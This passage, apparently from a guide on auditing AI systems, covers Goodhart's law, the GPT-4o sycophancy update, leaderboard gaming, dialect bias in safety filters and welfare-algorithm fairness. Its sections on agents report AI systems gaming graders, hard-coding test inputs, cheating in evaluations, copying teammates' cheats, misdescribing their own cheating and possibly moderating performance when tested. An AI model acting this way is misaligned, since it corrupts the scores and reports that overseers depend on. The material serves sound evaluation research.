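A Commission official was more positive, telling MLex that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success, with many companies already correcting their own faults. If so, the share of findings that a repeat test shows to be fixed would be better evidence of that success than the share of positive audit opinions.

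### Why process indicators are still needed

Despite these cases, auditors should examine procedures as well as outcomes, such as how many people a system wrongly rejected, because outcomes often appear too late. A rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved, and a pattern of discrimination may take years to reach a court. An auditor who examines a system before launch has no outcomes to count, but can check whether the company will record its decisions and whether a complaint reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

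Records also make other checks possible. Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts. The state auditors could challenge DCWP's review because employers had published their audits, however flawed. The DSA reports made Facebook's 72-hour definition public, so critics can now argue it is too generous. Such checks become impossible when records disappear. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, and they dropped one report from their data because its owner had removed it before they saved a proper copy.

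Poor results on process indicators are more informative than good ones. A company that cannot reconstruct its decisions can't give an adequate account of them, but a company with perfect records may still ignore what they contain. An auditor can partly address this problem by putting a test case through the process. BDO had no real dispute with which to test X's procedure, but an auditor in that position can submit a mock dispute and see whether anybody replies.

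## What happens when developers optimise the indicator

A company that knows which numbers an auditor will check has a reason to raise them, and may do so without improving anything else. In the hospital algorithm, cost was a poor measure of medical need before anyone tried to influence it. But an indicator can also start out valid and become misleading because developers train their models on it, use it to choose between versions or earn bonuses for raising it.

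The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He argued that a pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997, now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which may be older, is the similar claim that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more others will try to corrupt it.

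Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a measure fails or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: selection on noise, extreme values, mistaken causes and deliberate gaming. They often occur together, but each requires a different response from the auditor.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of the chatbot for teenagers, gives each a safety test and releases the version with the highest score. A score depends partly on how safe the version is and partly on luck, such as which questions were on the test. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model,

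indicator = true quality + noise

Suppose quality and noise are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If the developer could see true quality, the best of 100 versions would have an expected quality of about 2.5. The indicator is the sum of quality and noise, so its standard deviation is √2 and the highest score is expected to be about 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5. Because quality and noise vary equally, on average half of that score is noise, and the version that achieves it has an expected true quality of only about 1.8.

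| Versions tested | Winner's indicator | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Testing more versions still improves the true quality of the winning version, but the indicator rises twice as fast. An auditor who treats the rise in the indicator as the rise in quality will therefore overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

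The auditor can correct the overstatement by testing the winner again with new questions. The luck does not carry over, so the expected new score is 1.8. The auditor can also multiply the original score by the share of its variation that comes from quality, here one half. The auditor can estimate this share from the correlation between two independent tests of the same versions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as seemingly the easiest to beat, because such a correction is available. However, the correction doesn't reveal which of the 100 versions is best. That requires a better test, such as the average of four independent tests, which would cut the variance of the noise to a quarter and raise the winner's expected quality to 2.2.

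El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure too far may be useless or harmful, depending on how likely very large errors are. Suppose a test measures quality exactly, except that one version in 100 has a quirk that fools the scoring program and adds ten points. A developer who tests ten versions and keeps the top scorer gets an expected quality of 1.4. Testing 100 versions lowers that to 1.1, because there is a 63% chance that at least one has the quirk, and a version with the quirk wins however bad it is.

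### Extreme values

An indicator may track the objective only within the range people have studied. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for.

In an audit, the indicator might be how often a chatbot mentions a crisis line. Suppose an auditor compares 20 chatbots that mention one in between 10% and 60% of conversations about distress, and finds that those with higher rates serve teenagers better. A developer then trains its chatbot to mention the crisis line in every such conversation, even when a teenager is upset about failing a driving test. Teenagers learn to skip the message, including when they need it.

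A second test would not expose this problem, because the 100% figure is accurate. The auditor has to record the range the evidence covers and treat any value outside it as untested. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because a system's behaviour may change sharply with little or no warning.

### Mistaken causes

An indicator can correlate with safety without causing it. Companies with long safety documents may have safer products because a large safety team produces both. If a company without such a team has a language model write 300 pages of safety documents, it scores higher on document length, but its product is no safer. Paperwork indicators can fail in this way even when nobody intends to deceive the auditor.

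A developer can also change the shared cause. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. The students do better on two tests, but a student's result on one now predicts the result on the other less well. A developer might train a model on the format of multiple-choice safety questions. Its scores could then rise on several benchmarks that share this format, and the auditor might mistake this for independent confirmation that the model is safer. Before setting a target for a metric, the auditor should ask how users would be affected if the developer changed only that metric.

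### Deliberate gaming

A developer who knows which 100 harmful requests an auditor will send can train the chatbot to refuse those 100. The auditor then records a refusal rate of 100%, even if the chatbot refuses only 80% of similar requests. Developers can also exploit random variation in test results. If a chatbot has a 30% chance of passing a test on each run, a developer who is allowed to run the test five times and report the best result has an 83% chance of reporting a pass.

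Sometimes the evaluator creates the incentive to manipulate the indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly invented story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward. If an AI company pays staff for every safety fault they fix, staff may report one fault as five or take less care to avoid faults.

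### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

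During this kind of training, a model writes replies, a weighted set of reward signals scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

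Changes that are harmless separately can add up to a problem. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 for users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.74. If approval has a weight of 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to approval's weight, starting from zero, would therefore look safe separately but together favour the flattering reply.

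OpenAI's offline tests, run before users see a model, generally looked good. The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

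The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter from their feedback will also do well in a test that counts such feedback.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline tests, and consider blocking a release over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is a proxy or a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. In May 2025 the release process did not yet cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI published test results for this and other topics later that year.

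An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better indicator, but it still measures approval. A user may be satisfied for months with a chatbot that supports their bad decisions. Neither account gives the test scores or the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

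### Choosing the best result on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The ranking assumes that each model has a strength π and that model i beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The leaderboard converts these strengths into scores. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

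*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models and about two million comparisons. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants at once and could choose to publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

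Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see whether noise alone could give a company an advantage. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a 95% range of ±21 points, roughly as in the test with identical copies, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

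LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. LMArena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as the released model collects new votes. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggests a larger effect, but they summarise it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because testing helps the company find a better model.

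The programmer Simon Willison criticised the leaderboard's initial reply, which stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He thought this ignored the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of models and publish only the best score. LMArena later said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the leaderboard would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Collecting new votes works like retesting the best of the 100 chatbots. But a company that tests exactly ten equally good variants avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the score inflation it would get from testing 27.

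Companies can also train on data from the leaderboard. According to Singh and colleagues, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of these data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For ArenaHard, a language model compared the replies with those of a competing model.

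| Leaderboard data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that the gain does not apply to the leaderboard, because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlated 98.6% with the leaderboard's, but by Goodhart's law that correlation may not hold for a model tuned to leaderboard prompts. MMLU is also a weak comparison, because few people would expect training on conversations to improve exam results. The experiment shows that a developer can greatly improve one score without improving another, but it doesn't show whether users would find the resulting chatbot better or worse.

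Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

An AI agent can exploit a metric during the test, without help from its developer. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes "solution contamination", in which an agent finds the answer in a place that would not exist in the real task, from "grader gaming", in which it gets a high score without solving the task. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scorer counted this as a success.

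CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. For instance, o4-mini passed five of 498 software repair tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the fault. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

Longer tasks leave more room for a score to mislead. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating system's kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers also had hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would, and calculated

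gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on projects over 25,000. One agent's compiler, which should have translated code, was instead a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

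Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of "reward hacking", or exploiting the scoring method, but ordinary mistakes may explain much of it. Getting features to work together is harder than building them separately, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the cause were lack of skill. Either way, the visible score overstates the program's quality.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reduced this ambiguity by giving agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that a correct program always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so passing that test was a sign of cheating. The study covered 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

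When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated. Telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests also increased cheating. Of 68 agents who read this while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that were not told this and had no earlier work to look at. Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

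Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept. An auditor who ranked models by pass rate would have put it last.

Every task contained a test that an honest agent could not pass, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only GPT-5.6 Luna in 14 of the 17. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Still, the contrast between 7% and 94% shows that a test of agents working alone can greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

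In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in security exercises that a model can normally solve honestly. The model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the institute asked about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half of the time, so an auditor can't rely on a model's own account.

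Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models moderate their performance on evaluations.

### Checks and their costs

| Check | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use an indicator that the developer does not train on | Gains that exist only on the developer's own indicator | Learning what the developer trains on, and validating another indicator |
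| Write fresh test items | Memorised answers and lucky scores | Writing and rating new items, and weaker comparisons with earlier years |
| Compare public and private results | Training on the published test | Keeping items secret, so outsiders can't inspect them |
| Track the indicator against real outcomes | An indicator that no longer predicts harm | Months of data, and access to users' records |

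To find an indicator that the developer doesn't train on, the auditor has to ask for a list of the reward signals and the tests used to choose between versions. For the GPT-4o update, a suitable check would have been to present the model with users' false beliefs and bad plans and count how often it agreed. The developer also has to avoid using the indicator to choose between versions. If the auditor privately reports a score for each of 100 versions and the developer releases the one that scores highest, that score is inflated in the same way as a public one. Limiting how many versions the developer can submit reduces this inflation, but gives the developer less help in finding faults.

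Using new items takes a lot of time if people have to rate the replies. If two counsellors each spend three minutes on every reply, a new round of 1,000 replies takes 100 hours. Questions newly collected from the public may also repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Chatbot Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the auditor should reuse some secret items each year for comparison.

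Public and private results are also harder to compare when the tests differ in difficulty. Suppose the teenage chatbot gives safe replies to 98% of 500 public test messages and 90% of 500 private ones. The gap is eight points, with a 95% range of about five to 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the private messages may simply be harder. The auditor can check this with an older model whose training ended before the public messages appeared. If the older model scores 85% on the public messages and 82% on the private ones, difficulty may account for three of the eight points. The 95% range for the remaining five points runs from just below zero to about ten, so the auditor would need more messages before concluding that the developer had trained on the public test.

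Following real outcomes is the most direct check, but it is slow. If an auditor compares ten releases of a chatbot and finds a correlation of 0.6 between its safety score and the share of conversations without harm, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89. The auditor can learn more by checking whether low-scoring conversations within one release lead to more complaints or crises than high-scoring ones. The developer can also influence outcome data, for instance by making the complaint button harder to find.

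An auditor testing agents also needs to read transcripts of what they did. CAISI notes that reading them all by hand can take too long, while spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 1% of transcripts contain a cheat, an auditor who reads 50 has a 40% chance of finding one and would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance. A language model can search the rest, but it will miss some cases, so AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds. AISI adds that this extra work delays results and that cheating can invalidate an evaluation completely. Vaid recommends a safeguard that takes less effort, labelling an agent's work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

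### Whether auditors should abandon metrics

Expert judgement can catch problems that metrics don't show, but it is not a full substitute for metrics, even if optimisation can spoil any of them. In the GPT-4o incident, testers noticed a problem that the metrics did not show, but OpenAI could not tell from "slightly off" what was wrong or how serious it was. A company that wants to release a product can also dismiss a vague concern more easily than a failed threshold. Experts have their own biases too, and a developer can try to please them. OpenAI responded to the incident by giving testers more influence and adding a test for sycophancy.

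The example of the 100 chatbots shows why a flawed metric may still be worth using. Choosing a version at random gives an expected quality of zero, while choosing by the noisy indicator gives 1.8. If an expert's rating is equally noisy but its errors are unrelated to the indicator's, choosing by the average of the two raises the expected quality to 2.0.

This argument assumes moderate errors. When a fault in the scoring program produces enormous errors, as in the example based on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result, more selection can make the choice worse, and the auditor should stop using the metric until someone repairs it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also proposes ways to reduce the harm from overemphasising metrics.

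An auditor can also use a metric to fail models without relying on it to pass them. Once developers train on refusals, a refusal rate of 98% is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. But if a chatbot still answers 40% of clearly harmful requests after its developer has tried to raise its refusal rate, the auditor has good reason to fail it.

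## Deciding when objectives conflict

The indicators in an audit may favour different versions of a system, even if every indicator is valid and nobody has gamed any of them. Suppose a messaging service is choosing a safety filter, a program that blocks harmful messages before anyone reads them. It tests three candidates on 10,000 messages from each of two groups, who write in different dialects. In each group, 100 messages are harmful and 9,900 are harmless.

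| Filter | Harmful messages missed (of 200) | Harmless messages blocked, group A | Harmless messages blocked, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 198 (2%) | 594 (6%) |
| Lenient | 40 | 99 (1%) | 198 (2%) |
| Retrained on more messages from group B | 24 | 198 (2%) | 198 (2%) |

The strict filter stops the most harm, the lenient one blocks the fewest harmless messages, and the retrained one treats the groups most equally.

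### Real conflicts and apparent ones

Before weighing objectives against each other, the auditor should look for an option that is better on one objective and no worse on the others. Suppose the service currently uses an older filter that misses 30 harmful messages and wrongly blocks 198 messages in group A and 400 in group B. The retrained filter misses fewer harmful messages and wrongly blocks fewer messages in group B and the same number in group A, so the company has no reason to keep the old one, whichever objective it values most. If the company had compared the old filter only with the strict and lenient ones, it would have concluded that reducing one kind of error meant accepting more of the other.

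None of the three candidates beats another in this way. Economists say such options lie on the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires a value judgement. But the frontier contains only the options somebody has built, and a fourth filter might beat all three.

Wrong labels can also make objectives seem to conflict. Suppose raters who speak group B's dialect reread the 24 messages that the retrained filter missed and find that 15 were friendly banter, all of which the strict filter had blocked. With the labels corrected, the retrained filter has nine misses and 396 wrongful blocks, while the strict filter has ten misses and 807 wrongful blocks, so the strict filter is worse on both counts. Such mistakes do happen. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Sap and others in which raters who knew a tweet's likely dialect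 were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

A gap between groups may also be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in every language. With ten languages and 100 test messages in each, the best and worst observed rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 messages in each, the average gap was still 4.6 points. An auditor needs about 200 messages per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is ten points higher than the others, and about 800 if it is five points higher. Harmful and harmless messages each require samples of this size. The invented test has plenty of harmless messages, but 100 harmful ones per group are too few to compare reliably how well the filters protect each group.

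### Filters that misjudge some groups more than others

Researchers have documented unequal errors in safety filters since at least 2018, when Dixon and others showed that a filter can wrongly treat a word for a group of people as a sign of toxicity if the word appears often in abusive training examples. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, Sap and others found in 2019 that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labeled offensive by models trained on common hate-speech datasets. In 2021, Dias Oliva and others reported that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

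Newer filters have similar problems. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using 4,616 prompts and a language model's rewrites of each prompt in five dialects of English. The open filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful prompts in Standard American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

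Filters also flag text that mentions a group without attacking it. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial moderation tools, lists dialect mistaken for hate speech as one cause of false alarms. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way. Llama Guard 3, a widely used moderation model, flagged this friendly use at high rates for two of the three slurs tested, and mostly assigned it the same hazard categories as insulting use.

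*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that guardrails (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans significantly too often. Human reviewers would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. The guardrails may be more accurate than this percentage suggests, because harmful content is rare. In the invented test, the strict filter blocks only 4% of harmless messages, but about 81% of its blocks are wrong.

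An auditor who measures only one kind of error can misjudge which group a filter serves badly. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using harmless messages that resemble hate speech and hateful messages that contain no slurs or other marked words. The table shows results for three of the systems in three of the languages. The first figure is the share of harmless messages flagged, and the second is the share of hateful messages missed.

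| Language | Qwen3Guard, small version | Qwen3Guard, large version | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% / 15% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Arabic | 43% / 50% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% / 72% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The large Qwen3Guard seems to treat Hindi speakers best if we count only wrongful flags, but it misses more than three-quarters of hateful Hindi messages. PolyGuard makes both errors more often in Arabic than in English, so a different threshold for Arabic could reduce one error only by increasing the other. These error rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the test makers chose difficult messages, and all three systems were designed to judge requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety systems.

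Changing a threshold can also move a harm from one indicator to another. Suppose the messaging service uses the strict filter for group A and the lenient one for group B. The service then blocks 2% of harmless messages in each group, and the fairness gap disappears. But if each filter's misses are evenly split between the groups, the service misses five of the 100 harmful messages in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B.

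### Evidence that a better model can remove the trade-off

Sabadin and colleagues' results show that reducing wrongful flags does not always mean missing more harm. In nine of the eleven languages, the large Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one. In Arabic and Hindi, the large model flagged fewer harmless messages but missed more hate. It was barely better than the small model at distinguishing hateful messages from harmless ones in Arabic, and no better in Hindi.

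Kim and colleagues got an even clearer result by training a small text classifier several times, changing the mix of dialects but keeping the total amount of data the same. When all the data were in Standard American English, the classifier's accuracy was 95.0% on average but only 68.2% for the worst-served group. Its rate of wrongful flags in each dialect differed from the rate in Standard American English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When the six varieties had equal shares of the data, average accuracy rose to almost 100% and the gap in wrongful flags fell to zero. A training set with only 1% dialect prompts reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

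This experiment was probably easier than real moderation. The harmless prompts came from a collection of photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate safety benchmark, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the two sources. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and no native speakers checked them. Genuine examples of the dialect may be hard to collect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and others showing that automated filters disproportionately remove African American Language from language models' training text, and that it makes up as little as 0.007% of some large datasets.

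In the hospital case, too, a better prediction target improved both accuracy and fairness. These results justify asking a developer what it has tried before accepting that a trade-off is unavoidable, but they don't show that every conflict has a technical solution. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to predict defaults accurately while collecting little personal data. However well the bank trains its model, some of the data it didn't collect would have improved the predictions.

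### Ways to choose among the remaining options

If the conflict remains, the company needs a rule for choosing, and different rules select different filters.

| Rule | Filter selected |
|---|---|
| Catch at least 90% of harmful messages | Strict |
| Keep the gap in wrongful-block rates within 2 points, then miss as few harms as possible | Retrained |
| Treat one missed harm as equal to 5 wrongful blocks | Lenient |
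| Treat one missed harm as equal to 20 wrongful blocks | Retrained |
| Treat one missed harm as equal to 40 wrongful blocks | Strict |

**Minimum levels** prevent a company from making up for a serious failure on one objective with good results on another. Poretschkin and colleagues apply this idea as a veto, so an assessor must not call an application trustworthy if it has an unacceptable remaining risk in any dimension that needs medium or high protection. Minimum levels are also easy to check, but they rule out a candidate that narrowly misses as firmly as one that fails badly. The retrained filter catches 176 of the 200 harmful messages, four short of the 90% minimum, and choosing the strict filter instead would cause 396 more wrongful blocks. A set of minimum levels may also rule out every candidate. None of the filters both catches 90% of harms and keeps the gap within two points, so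 the company would have to build another filter, relax a minimum or offer no service.

**Strict priority** ranks the objectives and considers a lower one only to break ties on a higher one. It suits objectives that people refuse to compromise on, and it stops a company from gradually giving up safety for convenience. But a literal "safety first" rule selects a filter that blocks all 20,000 messages, because that filter misses no harm. In practice, a priority rule needs a limit on at least one objective. The rule in the second row of the table caps the gap between the groups before it minimises missed harms.

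**Explicit weights** allow a large gain on one objective to outweigh a small loss on another. If a missed harm counts as much as w wrongful blocks, the total cost of a filter is

w × missed harms + wrongful blocks

The weighted loss is 10w + 792 for the strict filter, 40w + 297 for the lenient one and 24w + 396 for the retrained one. The lenient filter has the lowest loss if w is below about 6, the retrained one if w is between about 6 and 28, and the strict one if w is higher. Publishing these ranges is more useful than publishing a single weight, because people who disagree about the exact value of w may still agree on the filter.

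The limits are estimates. Suppose the strict filter catches every harmful message that the retrained one does, plus 14 more. With only 200 harmful messages, the 95% range for this advantage is about 7 to 21, so the upper limit of 28 could be anywhere from about 19 to 57. A company that sets w at 25 can't be sure that the retrained filter is the right choice.

The formula also doesn't account for who is affected by the errors. Three-quarters of the strict filter's wrongful blocks affect group B. If the company counts each wrongful block in that group twice, the strict filter becomes the best option under the formula only when w exceeds about 57.

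**Expected cost** replaces a chosen weight with an estimate of damage. Suppose a wrongful block costs the sender $2 in time and annoyance, and 1% of missed harmful messages lead to damage of $5,000. A missed message then has an expected cost of $50, the same as 25 wrongful blocks, and the retrained filter is the better choice. If 2% of missed messages cause such damage, w rises to 50 and the strict filter is better. The choice depends on a small probability that the company may know only roughly. The company can test these assumptions against evidence and compare the result with the cost of hiring human moderators. Some people object to putting a price on injuries. A company that pays for neither kind of error may also underestimate the cost of both.

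**Deliberation** involves people who would live with the decision. The company could ask panels from both dialect groups how many wrongful blocks they would accept to stop one harmful message. If one panel says 10 and the other 25, both answers lead to the retrained filter, so the panels needn't agree on a number. If the answers are 10 and 40, the company knows exactly what they disagree about. Panels can also reject all the options, which no formula does. But deliberation is slow, a small panel may not represent its group, and the company may ignore the result.

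Metrics can support such discussions in a corporate audit. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own ethical principles. The external auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. The audit was most fruitful when the auditors and AstraZeneca's experts discussed different ways to measure a model's properties and challenged the assumptions behind them. Mökander and Floridi conclude that metrics in such audits should mainly prompt ethical deliberation, inform design choices and make a system's values visible, rather than determine whether the system is ethical.

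AstraZeneca couldn't resolve every conflict by choosing the more cautious option, because it trains AI systems to detect how patients react to drugs, and excessive rules could delay tools that save lives. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, even though nobody tested a model. The researchers did not measure whether the discussions improved any AI system. AstraZeneca also funded one researcher's doctoral studentship.

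### Where the law removes the choice

A company can only weigh options that are legal. The housing settlement described in *Algorithm Audits* bound Meta to fixed targets, so the company could not defend a more unequal system by arguing that it sold more advertisements. The law can also forbid a particular remedy. Since 1991, US law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests, which rules out the hiring equivalent of a separate filter threshold for each group.

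Other laws, such as New York City's Local Law 144, let employers decide how large a gap they will accept. An auditor should therefore first identify the unlawful options and mandatory thresholds, then present only the remaining choices as matters of judgement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced several of these conflicts when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports,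 MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city's developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so their fairness metric was the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this metric with three others for the original model.

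| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Under the city's metric, the rate of wrongful flags was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. Among applicants labelled as not needing investigation, it was 70% higher. The gap differs because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones, and the city's metric includes those people in the total. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the city's metric would have made the model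 look fairer than it was. Dutch applicants fared worse under the last metric.

When the city tried the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the opposite for the other cases. This almost eliminated the gap, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened another, between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not measured.

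Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed if the groups differ in how often they need investigation. The impossibility results rule out exact equality on all the common fairness metrics simultaneously, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. No theorem requires a correction for nationality to harm parents, and the city could have looked for a version that avoided that harm if it had measured the effect.

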